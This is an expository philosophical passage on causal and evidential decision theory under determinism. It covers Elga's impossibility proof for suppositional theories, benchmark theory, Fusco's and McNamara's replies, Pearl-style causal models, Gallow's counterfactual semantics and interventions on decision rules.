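To be in this scientist's position, someone would need strong evidence for an exact description of the universe but be unable to work out what it implied about her own choice. She might get this description from a being who knew the position of every particle and gave her a list far too long to calculate with. Such a being is no stranger than the one in Newcomb's problem who can predict which boxes she'll take. So Dorr can explain why no working cosmologist has to worry about Betting on History, but an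 agent who faced it and followed his version of CDT would still bet against a past she was sure of.

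## One agent facing both bets: Elga's impossibility proof

A causalist wants to endorse the theory of physics she believes and to treat the past as settled. Lewis's account keeps the past settled but makes her deny the theory, while Dorr's lets her endorse the theory but makes the past depend on what she does. Ahmed had already shown that several existing theories of how to suppose that she takes an option fail to give her both. Elga compares ruling out such theories one by one to a game of whack-a-mole, and his own short proof also covers theories that nobody has thought of yet.

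### Two choices with the same credences

The first choice is the same as the scientist's bet, except that the agent responds with her hand instead of a sentence. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose the agent's credence in D is above one half. She raises her hand to endorse D and keeps it down to deny D.

In the second choice her options and credences are the same, but she cares about different things. H is a proposition about the state of the world at the first moment of 1900. It is true if that state, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. She very much wants H to be true, which is worth M to her, and she slightly prefers to keep her hand down, which is worth T:

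| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, this is the table for Newcomb's problem. She can't influence what happened in 1900, and keeping her hand down is better by T whether H is true or false.

### Three claims

Elga's target is any theory that values an option by supposing that the agent takes it and averaging over how things might then turn out:

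U(A) = Σ Crᴬ(O) × v(O)

Here Crᴬ stands for the credences she uses when she supposes that she does A. A supposition function turns her ordinary credences into Crᴬ. Elga requires only that Crᴬ satisfy the laws of probability and give A a probability of 1.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) fits this description, with Crᴬ as her ordinary credences conditional on A. So does Gibbard and Harper's causal decision theory (CDT), which uses her credences in counterfactuals. Lewis's version keeps her credence in each dependency hypothesis fixed and conditions on the act within each. A new kind of conditional, or a new list of hypotheses, will normally just produce another supposition function.

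Elga shows that these three claims can't all be true:

- *Bet.* The first choice is possible, and in it the agent should raise her hand, which endorses D.
- *Two-box.* The second choice is possible, and in it she should keep her hand down, whatever positive values M and T have.
- *Suppositional.* Some theory that uses a single supposition function gets all such choices right.

### The proof

Her credences are the same in both choices, so a single supposition function gives her the same supposed credences in both. Call them a to f:

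| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros follow from the meanings of H and D. If D is true and her hand goes up, then the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entailed that it would, so H is true. There is therefore no possible world where she raises her hand, D is true and H is false. H and D together also entail that her hand goes up, so there is no possible world where both are true and her hand stays down. The other six numbers can be anything from 0 to 1, as long as each row adds up to 1.

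The proof then takes five steps.

1. In the first choice, raising her hand wins if D is true, which has a probability of a. Keeping it down wins if D is false, which has a probability of d + f. So Bet requires d + f < a.
2. In the second choice, raising her hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth Md + T, since she gets T for certain. So Two-box requires M(a + b) < Md + T.
3. Dividing by M and rearranging gives a + b − d < T/M. This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d can't be positive. Therefore a ≤ d − b.
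4. Steps 1 and 3 together give d + f < d − b, and so f + b < 0.
5. But f and b are probabilities, so their sum can't be negative.

Each reply from the earlier cases gives up one of the three claims. Lewis's appeal to miracles means giving up Bet. EDT and Dorr's account give up Two-box, as do Selective CDT and Kment's theory in this case. Williamson and Sandgren's appeal to impossible worlds means giving up Suppositional. Elga thinks each claim can reasonably be rejected, but as a causalist he finds them all attractive and wishes he didn't have to choose.

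### The conflict in numbers

Suppose her credence in D is 0.9 and stays there whichever act she supposes. When she supposes she raises her hand, D implies H, so her credence in H must be at least 0.9. When she supposes she keeps it down, D rules H out, so her credence in H can be at most 0.1. So her credence in H can't also stay fixed. If M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, raising her hand is worth at least 900,000 and keeping it down at most 101,000, so she should raise it.

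Elga separately proves that the same reasoning works for other numbers. If D stays at x and H stays at h, then h must be at least x and at most 1 − x, so x can be at most one half. This means that no list of dependency hypotheses can keep both D and H independent of her choice, because any such list produces a supposition function.

Now suppose that the probability of H stays fixed at h while the probability of D can vary. If she raises her hand, D is true only if H is true, so endorsing D wins with probability at most h. If she keeps it down, H is true only if D is false, so denying D wins with probability at least h. So an agent who holds H fixed never does better by endorsing D than by denying it, whatever her credences are.

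An example shows how Lewis's and Dorr's accounts divide up the problem. Suppose again that her credence in D is 0.9, and that she thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or keep it down. Suppose also that if D is false, it would be false whatever she did, and H is as likely to be true as false and has nothing to do with her choice. Then:

| | Credence in D, supposing either act | Credence in H, supposing she raises her hand | Credence in H, supposing she keeps it down | First choice | Second choice |
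|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis (past fixed) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | deny D | keep it down |
| Dorr (laws fixed) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | endorse D | raise it |

On Lewis's account, her credence in D falls to 0.45 because in half of the worlds where D is true, she could do what she supposes only if a miracle occurred. EDT gives the same numbers as Dorr's account in this case.

### If the laws leave each act a chance

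The zeros depend on D being deterministic. Suppose instead that D is chancy, and that H is the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, gives her hand a 99 per cent chance of going up. If H is false, that chance is 1 per cent. Either movement can now follow either kind of past without breaking a law.

She can then keep her credence in D at 0.9 and her credence in H at 0.5, treat the two as independent, and use the same numbers whichever act she supposes:

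| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing either act | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Endorsing D is worth 0.9 and denying it is worth 0.1. In the second choice, keeping her hand down is worth T more than raising it. All three claims hold, and Lewis's formula gives both results, because now a hypothesis that specifies the laws and the whole past leaves both of her options open.

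This works for any nonzero chance. So the proof doesn't affect a causalist who is certain that the laws leave each of her options some chance, but it still applies to anyone who thinks a particular deterministic theory is probably true.

Someone whose credence in a deterministic D is only 0.2 can keep D and H fixed separately, but not their conjunction. If the probability of D stays at 0.2, the probability that both are true is 0.2 when she supposes that she raises her hand and zero when she supposes that she keeps it down. A prize for both being true would give her a reason to raise her hand, even though she can't influence either.

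As in the chancy version of Suzie's bet, most people who follow CDT will still be disappointed. If D is true and H was as likely as not beforehand, H will be false for about 99 per cent of those who keep their hands down. It's also odd that a chance of one in a billion makes the three claims consistent when a chance of zero doesn't, since no agent could notice the difference.

### Comparing options within each state

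One way to give up Suppositional is to change what the agent averages. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, proposes rating an option by how much better or worse it is than the alternatives in the same state of the world. The title refers to *The Lord of the Rings*, where Frodo wishes he lived in other times and Gandalf tells him that we can only decide what to do with the time we have. Likewise, according to Wedgwood, an agent can't choose between states, so how good one state is compared with another is irrelevant to the decision.

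The blog post *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* gives the formula. If B(K) is the average value of all the options in state K, the score of option A is

Σ Cr(K | A) × (V(A & K) − B(K))

The theory uses credences conditional on the act, as EDT does, but requires states outside the agent's control, as CDT does. In Newcomb's problem, whether or not the million is there, taking one box yields 500 dollars less than the average for that state and taking both yields 500 more, so the theory recommends taking both.

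Wedgwood doesn't simply accept CDT because of a case by Andy Egan. An agent can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, because she would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. She is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT, she should press if her credence that she is a psychopath is below 0.1, which Wedgwood thinks is plainly irrational. On his theory, pressing scores about −45 and not pressing about −5, so she shouldn't press.

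Elga notes that benchmark theory is consistent with both Bet and Two-box. In the first choice, if the states are D and its negation, endorsing D scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and denying it scores −0.4. In the second, if the states are H and its negation, keeping the agent's hand down scores T/2 and raising it scores −T/2.

But these results depend on using different states for each choice. Suppose she uses all four combinations of H and D in the first choice. If H and D are both true, she can only raise her hand, so that option has nothing to be compared with and scores zero. The same goes for keeping her hand down if D is true and H is false. That leaves the cases where D is false. Denying D wins in those cases, so she should deny D after all.

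The theory also gives bad advice in cases that have nothing to do with determinism. In one of the blog post's examples, an agent can press a red button, a green button or neither. Her duplicate in another room has the same options, and she is confident that they will choose alike. Her payoffs in dollars are these:

| | Duplicate presses red | Duplicate presses green | Duplicate presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
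| Press red | 5 | 30 | 200 |
| Press green | 55 | 0 | 40 |
| Press neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The column averages are 40, 30 and 100. Since she expects her duplicate to match her, red scores about −35, green −30 and neither −40. The theory therefore recommends green, which will almost certainly pay nothing, even though pressing neither guarantees 60 dollars.

Wedgwood suggests removing options that are worse than some other option in every state before working out the averages. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* points out that it is unclear what justifies removing an option that the theory itself ranks first. Removing such options also doesn't help much here. Without green, the averages in the first and last columns are 32.5 and 130, so red scores about −27.5 and the option "neither" scores −70. The theory now recommends red, which will almost certainly pay 5 dollars.

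### Credences that change during deliberation

The proof uses the same letters for both choices because the agent's credences are the same in both. Elga admits in a note that this is slightly odd, because if her credences are the same but she wants different things, she must be ignorant or mistaken about what she wants in at least one of the choices. He suggests describing the possibilities without mentioning her preferences.

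Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, argues that the proof goes wrong because of its shared credences. Like Schwarz, she compares the case to Newcomb's problem, with the laws of nature as the predictor. H is in effect the proposition that D predicts a raised hand. The agent is sure that the true laws predict her correctly and fairly sure that these laws are D. So as she becomes more confident that she'll raise her hand, she also becomes more confident in H.

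CDT already has to deal with this kind of feedback. In a case by Gibbard and Harper, a traveller tries to avoid Death, whose appointment book already lists either Damascus or Aleppo and is almost always right. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and she is 60 per cent confident that the book lists Damascus. Going to Aleppo is then worth 6 and going to Damascus 4. But once she sets off for Aleppo, she has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and Damascus starts to look better.

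In other cases the feedback reinforces a choice. In Fusco's main example, a predictor has left 10 dollars in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay there, or 15 dollars in Secaucus if she predicted that the agent would go there. An agent who is 75 per cent confident that she'll stay values staying at 7.50 dollars and going at 3.75 dollars, so she stays and becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

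Now suppose she starts with the same credences but faces a different problem. A second predictor put 20 dollars in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and 5 dollars are waiting in Secaucus whatever he expected. This is a small Newcomb's problem, so she goes to Secaucus and becomes less confident that the 20 dollars are in her account.

By the time the agent acts, her credences differ between the two problems. Fusco therefore accepts that no single set of credences at the moment of choice could support both of Elga's verdicts, but denies that this prevents an agent who starts with a single set from reaching both.

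The logical point is correct, but the bet on D doesn't work like the choice between the two towns. Each town pays if the prediction was right. In the bet on D, endorsing D pays if D is true, and denying it pays if D is false. Suppose the agent is now almost certain that she'll raise her hand, and her credence in D is still 0.9. Her credence in H is then at least 0.9, say 0.95. Fusco holds fixed anything that the agent is certain she can't influence, so her credence in H stays at 0.95 when she supposes that she keeps her hand down. But H and a lowered hand entail that D is false. Denying D would therefore win with a probability of at least 0.95, and endorsing it wins with a probability of 0.9.

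As shown earlier, endorsing D never does better when H stays fixed. This holds whatever the agent's credences are, so it holds at every stage of her deliberation. To make endorsing D the better option, Fusco would have to let H vary in the first choice and hold D fixed. Fusco says her approach doesn't need to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but in this bet the answer determines which option is better.

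### Letting the decision settle what stays fixed

Elga suggests exploring a theory that uses different supposition functions for different decisions. It could hold the laws fixed in the first choice and the past fixed in the second. McNamara's theory is of this general kind, since context determines what a supposition holds fixed. He bases it on how people use counterfactuals in conversation.

In one of his examples, from Sidney Morgenbesser, someone turns down a bet on a coin while it is in the air. The coin lands heads, and a friend says, "If you had accepted, you would've won." This seems true even if the coin is chancy. But the coin landed after the person turned down the bet, so holding only the past fixed can't explain why. McNamara's explanation is that we hold heads fixed because how the coin landed is what matters in this conversation, and accepting the bet wouldn't have affected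 it. If the friend had said, "If I had flipped a different coin, you would've won," we wouldn't hold heads fixed, because which coin he flips affects how it lands.

A decision raises questions in the same way. As in the scientist's bet, their answers must not depend on the agent's choice, must be compatible with every option and must be detailed enough to settle the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, so McNamara's theory recommends taking both boxes. The first of Elga's choices works like the scientist's bet, so the agent should endorse D.

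The second choice raises two questions. One is whether H is true. The other has three possible answers:

| | D is true | D is false, H is true | Both are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | M | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | T | M + T | T |

If D is true, raising her hand guarantees that H is true and keeping it down guarantees that H is false. So raising it is better in the first column, and the argument that keeping it down is better in every case no longer works.

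The agent can't hold the answers to both questions fixed, because some combinations of answers rule out one of her options. In cases like this, McNamara uses the most detailed question that each of the competing questions answers. Here only a trivial question with one answer qualifies, so nothing stays fixed except what she already takes for granted. On his theory, credences in counterfactuals then equal conditional credences, so CDT gives the same values as EDT. With the numbers from the earlier example, raising her hand is worth 950,000 and keeping it down is worth 51,000.

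McNamara therefore accepts Bet and rejects Two-box. EDT does too, but unlike EDT, his theory recommends taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. He disagrees with Elga's claim that the argument for taking both boxes applies equally to the choice about 1900. He argues that taking both boxes is better on every acceptable reading of the counterfactuals, while keeping the hand down is better only on some.

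This distinction becomes harder to defend if the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses the laws. Suppose she derived her prediction from D and the state of the world in 1900, and the agent knows this. If D is true, taking one box gets the million and taking both gets only the thousand. Whether D is true then becomes a second question in Newcomb's problem too, with the same three kinds of answer. The two questions compete, so the theory recommends taking one box.

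McNamara considers a similar objection, that the agent could hold fixed whether the predictor is accurate. He replies that accuracy isn't independent of her choice, because she has to believe she could make the prediction wrong. But she doesn't believe she can influence D. He could say instead that people don't normally think about the laws when they hear about Newcomb's problem. The advice would then depend on how much the agent knows about the predictor's method, even though her knowledge doesn't affect whether the million is there.

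In the recorded lecture *Counterfactuals, Compatibilism, and Rational Choice*, Robert Stalnaker (2021) compares the puzzle about counterfactuals with the consequence argument against free will. He argues that the puzzle should make us look more closely at how counterfactuals guide practical reasoning. McNamara says that Stalnaker's treatment of these bets is broadly similar to his own but doesn't allow for several competing questions.

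They also disagree about a case that McNamara adapts from Brian Hedden, in which the agent bets on whether the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that she takes the first of two bets. The odds are the same as Suzie's, with taking the first bet in place of lowering her hand. Stalnaker treats this as the same as betting on the past. McNamara treats it as different, because H describes a specific past state, while this proposition mixes the past with the laws. Each answer to whether the proposition is true rules out one of the bets, so only the trivial question remains. The agent can then only win 1 dollar with the first bet or lose 1 dollar with the second, so she should take the first.

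### Both prizes at once

Elga expects more trouble from decisions that combine his two choices. Suppose that the agent raises her hand or keeps it down just once, and the payoffs from both choices apply. Being right about D is now worth k:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | M + k | M | impossible | 0 |
| Keep it down | impossible | M + T + k | T | T + k |

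Fusco also discusses this combination and sees it as a trade-off between k and T. D is probably true, so raising the hand will probably gain k, but it costs T. If T is 1,000 dollars, the agent should raise her hand when k is 2,000 and keep it down when k is 100. This advice seems sensible, but it's hard to find a theory that implies it.

Here M is 1,000,000, and the credences are those from the earlier example. If the agent holds the past fixed, keeping her hand down is better by T + 0.1k, which is 1,200 dollars when k is 2,000. If she holds the laws fixed, raising it is better by 0.9M − T + 0.8k, which is 900,600 dollars for the same k. The two ways of supposing disagree for every positive value of k, and neither produces the trade-off. A theory could hold the past fixed when k is small and the laws fixed when k is large, but it would need a reason to switch at a particular value of k.

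McNamara's theory doesn't have this problem. Whether H is true no longer settles the outcome, because k depends on D, so the agent should use the question with three answers. Even if we say that each prize raises its own question, the questions compete and she falls back on conditional credences, which give the same result:

U(raise) = 0.95M + 0.9k

U(keep it down) = 0.05M + T + 0.1k

So the theory gives definite advice about the combined choice, but it advises her to raise her hand however small k is. When k is 100 dollars, she gives up a guaranteed 1,000 dollars for an expected gain of 80 dollars on D and some good news about 1900. Someone who became a causalist because of Newcomb's problem is unlikely to want this result.

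The trade-off does follow if she values each prize under its own supposition, holding D fixed for k and H fixed for M. Raising her hand then gains her 0.8k and costs her T, so she should raise it if k is more than 1,250 dollars. But this method fails if we add a prize for H and D both being true. She can't influence either, so she should be equally likely to win that prize whatever she does. Yet she can't suppose that she keeps her hand down while both are true.

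*Decision-making under determinism* points to a framework that Leonard Savage published in 1954, in which a state together with any option determines an outcome. A combination of laws and past can be a state even if it rules out one of the options. The agent then fills in the two impossible cells of the table from the terms of the bets. If H and D are true and she keeps her hand down, she gets M + T. If D is true, H is false and she raises it, she gets k. Using her ordinary credences for the four states (0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05), she finds that:

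U(raise) = 0.5M + 0.9k

U(keep it down) = 0.5M + T + 0.1k

She should again raise her hand only if k is more than 1,250 dollars. An added prize for H and D both being true would make no difference, because it would have a probability of 0.45 whether or not she raised her hand. This approach satisfies Bet and Two-box but gives up Suppositional, because it assigns values to combinations that no possible world contains. As with impossible worlds, an agent who cares about more than the prizes needs some other account of what would happen in those combinations. Gallow tries to provide one with a semantics that keeps both the past and the laws when she supposes a different choice.

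## Setting a choice from outside in a causal diagram

Gallow's semantics uses causal models, which statisticians and economists use to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system. A causal model consists of variables and structural equations, and each equation specifies how one variable depends on others. The symbol := shows the direction of influence, so "Y := 2X" means that changing X would change Y, but not vice versa. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a general method for reasoning about causes with these equations. Applied to a decision, the method defines exactly what it means to vary an act while holding fixed whatever the act doesn't affect.

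### Deleting one equation

A model of Newcomb's problem needs three main variables. A is the agent's act, which is 1 if she takes only the opaque box and 0 if she takes both. P is the prediction, which is 1 if the predictor expected her to take only the opaque box and 0 otherwise. W is the number of dollars she wins. Neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, so MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a background variable to explain why the two usually match. This is the agent's predisposition, S, which is 1 if she is inclined to take one box. The equations could be:

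A := S

P := S (with a 1 per cent chance of error)

W := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A)

If the agent learns that she takes one box, she can infer that S is 1, so she becomes 99 per cent sure that P is 1 too. Evidential decision theory (EDT) reasons in this way. Pearl's do-operator represents a different supposition, an intervention in which something outside the model sets A. To work out what follows from do(A = 1):

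1. Delete the equation A := S.
2. Put A := 1 in its place.
3. Keep the other equations, and use them to calculate the remaining variables.

A now gives no information about S. If the agent thinks that both values of S are equally likely, then:

Pr(P = 1 | A = 1) = 0.99

Pr(P = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5

She expects $500,000 under do(A = 1) and $501,000 under do(A = 0), the same values that causal decision theory (CDT) gave earlier. In this notation, evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by E(W | A = a) and CDT values it by E(W | do(A = a)), where E is the expected value.

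James Woodward illustrates the same difference with a barometer in *Causation and Manipulability*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A low reading is evidence of a storm because air pressure affects both. But someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather.

### The law behind the act

In the Newcomb model, the regularity A := S governs what the agent does. When she supposes a different act, she exempts herself from this regularity but assumes that everything else, including the predictor, still follows its own regularities. Pearl allows this because he treats each equation as a separate mechanism that something could disrupt without affecting the others.

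The exemption is usually harmless because the model covers only part of the world. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure the effects of do(A = a). The experimenter finds people similar to the agent, tells each one to perform a randomly chosen act, and makes sure the predictor can't foresee these instructions. The instructions come from outside the model, but they don't break any law of physics.

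A model of an entire deterministic world has nothing outside it. Suppose that C is the state of the universe long ago and that F is a function that gives the act the laws produce from any such state. Let M be 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if there isn't. Then we could write:

A := F(C)

M := 0 if A = F(C), and 1 otherwise

Setting A to anything other than F(C) deletes the first equation and keeps the second, so C stays the same and M becomes 1. This version of the model gives Lewis's answer that the past would have been the same and a law would have been broken. An agent who used it to bet on the laws would have the same problem as before.

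Woodward notes that an intervention resembles Lewis's miracle. Both separate an act from its usual causes, so that one can see what the act itself brings about. He suggests that this explains why Lewis's ranking of worlds works as well as it does, since the ranking roughly picks out the relationships that remain stable under interventions. But any definition of an intervention has to mention causes, and Lewis hoped to explain causation without mentioning them.

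Lewis's miracle also happens a little before the act, while an intervention changes the variable directly. Schwarz's blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* shows why this matters with an example from Jonathan Bennett, in which a dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on a valley road. Suppose we set the number of cars on the road at that moment to zero. Cars still drove onto the road just before, so the model implies that there would have been an inquiry into how they vanished. Lewis avoids this by letting the recent past differ, so that the cars never reach the road.

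Structural equations can also express Dorr's answer. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, point out that in the usual models, the actual and supposed worlds share all background factors and every equation that nobody has intervened on. Backtracking versions of these models keep all the equations and let the background factors differ. In the model of a deterministic world, this means keeping A := F(C) and changing C. Park and colleagues give the example of a student who skipped a revision class and failed an exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if someone had forced them to attend, or if we had seen them attending. In the second case, we might also suppose that they were more hard-working. The equations alone don't determine which supposition an agent should use when she deliberates.

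### Whether anything could carry out the intervention

It's natural to object that if the laws and the past determine that the woman's hand stays down, nothing could intervene to raise it. Woodward considers whether an intervention has to be physically possible. He lists four conditions that an intervention I on a variable X must meet if we want to use it to find out whether X affects Y:

1. I alone determines X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
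2. I doesn't affect Y except through X. (A drug trial fails this condition if taking any pill makes patients feel better.)
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I doesn't change any other causes of Y, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physical process that could change the moon's pull and meet these conditions. Moving another massive object to shift the moon, for example, could affect the tides directly. Woodward answers that the intervention doesn't have to be physically possible. It is enough that we have well-supported theories that tell us what would happen if it took place, and Newton's theory does this for the tides. He rules out only interventions that are logically, conceptually or mathematically incoherent. (Strandin argues that Woodward's notion of a possible intervention is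 ambiguous.)

This answer works well for ordinary decisions. We can use physics to work out how a raised hand would move the air around it, even if the past determined that the hand would stay down. But a raised hand is logically inconsistent with the exact past and the deterministic laws combined, so Woodward's standard rules out an intervention that raises the hand while keeping both.

Pearl thinks that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Alexander Reutlinger disagrees, because we can imagine setting the state of the universe at one time to a different value and then use the laws to calculate what follows. This works for later times, but the bets depend on whether the new state followed the actual past by breaking a law or followed a different past lawfully, and the method leaves that open.

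Most choices also fail Woodward's conditions for an intervention. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition causes her choice and also affects her winnings through the prediction, which violates condition 3. Even a free choice can violate this condition. An experimenter can freely decide to set a barometer according to the air pressure, and its reading will still match the weather. So CDT requires the agent to evaluate her choice as if it were an intervention, even when she knows it isn't. A causalist can defend this as the way to isolate the choice's own effects, but a defender of EDT will reply that the agent is evaluating something that won't happen.

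### Gallow's two bets

Gallow wants the agent to be able to suppose a different act without changing M or C. He argues for this with two bets that have the same payoffs. The agent is certain that the laws are deterministic, that miracles never happen and that the universe began in state c. In Betting on a Miracle, "yes" means that there is no miracle, and in Betting on the Past, it means that the universe began in state c.

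| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

It seems obvious that she should take bet a both times. But on Lewis's account, b is better by a dollar in Betting on a Miracle, whichever bet she is going to take. If she is going to take a, she'll win $10, but taking b would have required a miracle and paid $11. If she is going to take b, she'll win $1, but taking a would have required a miracle and paid nothing. Dorr's account has the same problem with Betting on the Past, because a different choice would have required a different initial state.

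Gallow holds that a counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it. For Betting on a Miracle, let A be 1 if she takes a and 0 if she takes b. His model has one equation:

W := 10 × A × (1 − M) + 1 × (1 − A) × (1 − M) + 11 × (1 − A) × M

M is 0, and no equation makes it depend on A. Setting A to 0 therefore leaves M at 0, and she would win $1 with b. She would win $10 with a, so CDT recommends a. A similar model with a variable for the initial state gives the same result for Betting on the Past.

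Anyone can write down a model that gives the answer they want. As Gallow says, it's just as easy to write one in which the result of an election depends on whether he cut his toenails. For a model with one equation to be correct, he requires that:

- its variables are distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values is possible
- the equation still holds in all worlds "not too different" from ours where the variables on the right-hand side take other values
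- the variables on the right-hand side don't influence each other

The last condition seems to be a problem if Lewis is right that she could have taken b only if there had been a miracle, because M then seems to depend on A. Gallow replies that for A to influence M, taking a would have to guarantee that there was no miracle. She could have taken a in slightly different ways, and on Lewis's account each of those would also have required a miracle. So she takes a with a miracle in some nearby worlds and without one in ours, and A doesn't determine M. On Dorr's account, none of these worlds contains a miracle, so M doesn't vary with A at all. The same reasoning, with the two accounts swapped, shows that the initial state doesn't depend on A either.

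This argument requires Gallow to reject strong centring, the principle that if a supposition is actually true, the only world to consider is our own. He argues that if Jesus hadn't been born, there would have been no Catholic Church, and so no religious dispute to lead to the Defenestration of Prague in 1618. But Jesus's birth didn't guarantee the Defenestration, because small differences in how he was born could have completely changed the next sixteen centuries. With strong centring, any event that actually happened would guarantee everything that came after it. Schwarz grants that a causal equation should hold however the cause comes about, but he asks what happens if we describe an option so precisely that it couldn't have come about in relevantly different ways. Gallow answers that other things in the world could still have been slightly different.

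### The step Gallow rejects

Gallow gives up Closure, the rule that whatever follows from what would have been the case would also have been the case. He uses one model that includes the act and the laws, and another that includes the act and the initial state. No correct model can include all three, because the initial state and unbroken laws entail which bet she takes, so some combinations of values are impossible. The model with A := F(C) fails for the same reason. Gallow can therefore accept both that no law would have been broken if she had chosen otherwise and that the initial state would have been the same. Without Closure, it doesn't follow from these two claims that she would have made the same choice.

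Unlike Williamson and Sandgren, Gallow doesn't need an impossible world. His theory also avoids Elga's proof, which relies on a probability that H and D are both true when the agent supposes that she acts. That probability doesn't exist without a model that contains H, D and the act.

The drawback is that Gallow's theory sometimes doesn't determine what the agent should choose. Suppose the same payoffs now depend on whether it is true both that there are no miracles and that the initial state was c. The theory doesn't determine which bet the agent should take. For the same reason, it doesn't determine what the agent should do in Elga's combined choice.

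Gallow isn't sure what she should do, so he doesn't think this counts against his theory. She can't control the laws or the initial state, but he points out that someone can control whether two things are both true without controlling either one. Suppose you leave a coin in your pocket, so it doesn't land heads and it doesn't land tails. You couldn't have made it land heads, and you couldn't have made it land tails, but you could have made it land one way or the other by tossing it.

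Schwarz objects that advice about separate deals should also apply to their combination. Suppose one deal wins or loses a dollar depending on whether the laws are unbroken, and another does so depending on whether the initial state was c. Gallow says the agent should accept each deal. A single deal that pays their total seems equivalent to accepting both, but the theory gives no advice about it because it depends on both facts. Gallow replies by returning to the coin. It can be reasonable to bet that a coin you toss won't land heads, and to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will land on neither. But that last bet pays only if both claims are true, whereas Schwarz's deal pays the sum of two separate deals. A coin deal that paid the sum of the two bets would be worth exactly what they are worth together.

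Schwarz also describes a case where all the variables fit in one model. Suppose the laws have a certain form with an adjustable constant, which is actually 1. If it had been 0, the same initial state would have led to a history in which some past event never happened and the agent bet that it never happened. In the actual world the event did happen, and she doesn't make the bet. The model includes one variable for whether unbroken laws of this form hold and another for the initial state. These facts are consistent with her betting and with her not betting, because they don't specify the constant. If we keep both facts and set her act to making the bet, the model implies that the past event would never have happened and she would have won.

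Gallow replied that he had oversimplified his theory. An earlier version also required the conditions for a correct model to hold in the worlds reached by supposing different values, which rules out the model. Schwarz finds this requirement strange, because a world with a miracle may have a different causal structure from ours.

His most serious objection is that two correct models of parts of the world should fit together into a larger one. Gallow agrees that existing methods can't always combine them and thinks better methods would be worth developing. But if somebody succeeds and uses the larger model to set the act to the option the agent didn't take, then either the initial state changes (Dorr's answer), a law is broken (Lewis's), or the result is logically impossible (Williamson and Sandgren's). Gallow's theory was meant to avoid all three.

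### Changing the rule behind an act

An agent could also suppose that she has a different way of deciding. MacDermott and colleagues represent this with mechanised causal graphs, in which each ordinary variable has a "mechanism" variable that sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, this rule replaces the predisposition S. The rule has one arrow to the act and another to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor bases her forecast on how the agent decides.

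The agent can now intervene in two places. If she sets the act, she cuts the arrow from her rule to the act, and the prediction stays the same, so taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more. If she sets the rule, both arrows stay, so the act and the prediction change together. Each option then has the value that EDT gives it. So she can use causal reasoning throughout and still conclude that she should take one box.

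The difference is even clearer when both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the money. Suppose the agent sees the million. If the agent sets the act and takes what she sees into account, taking both boxes gives her 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000. But people who would take both boxes on seeing the million rarely see it, and with a 99 per cent reliable predictor they win an average of 11,000 dollars. People who would take only the million if they saw it, and the thousand otherwise, win an average of 990,010 dollars.

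To get this second result, the agent has to ignore what she has seen when she chooses her rule. MacDermott and colleagues call this being updateless. (Functional decision theory is updateless too, but it treats every copy of the agent's program as depending on her choice of rule.) They think these differences are particularly relevant to AI systems, because others can copy or inspect a system's code.

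Intervening on the agent's rule instead of her act moves the exemption from the act to the rule. Her act now follows from her rule, but her rule no longer follows from whatever gave it to her, such as her upbringing. In a deterministic world, the laws and the distant past determine her rule as well. To suppose that she has a different rule, she must still suppose a different past or a broken law, or use a model that leaves out either the past or the laws.

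### Measuring which theory does better

Setting the act can lead to the opposite advice from setting the rule. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often claim one decision theory does better than another without saying how they measure this. He uses structural equations to define both the theories and a measure of how well they do.

In his framework, an agent is a particular set of values for the background factors, and the equations determine everything else about her, including her act. Write U for her winnings and U(a) for what she would win if an intervention set her act to a. This intervention deletes the equation for her act and keeps her background factors the same. Let m be her own model of the world, which could be mistaken. The two theories are then:

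EDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(U | A = a; m)

CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(U(a); m)

An intervention that sets the act to what it would have been anyway changes nothing else. So the framework exempts an agent from her own equation only when she supposes an option she doesn't take, just as Lewis needs a miracle only for such options.

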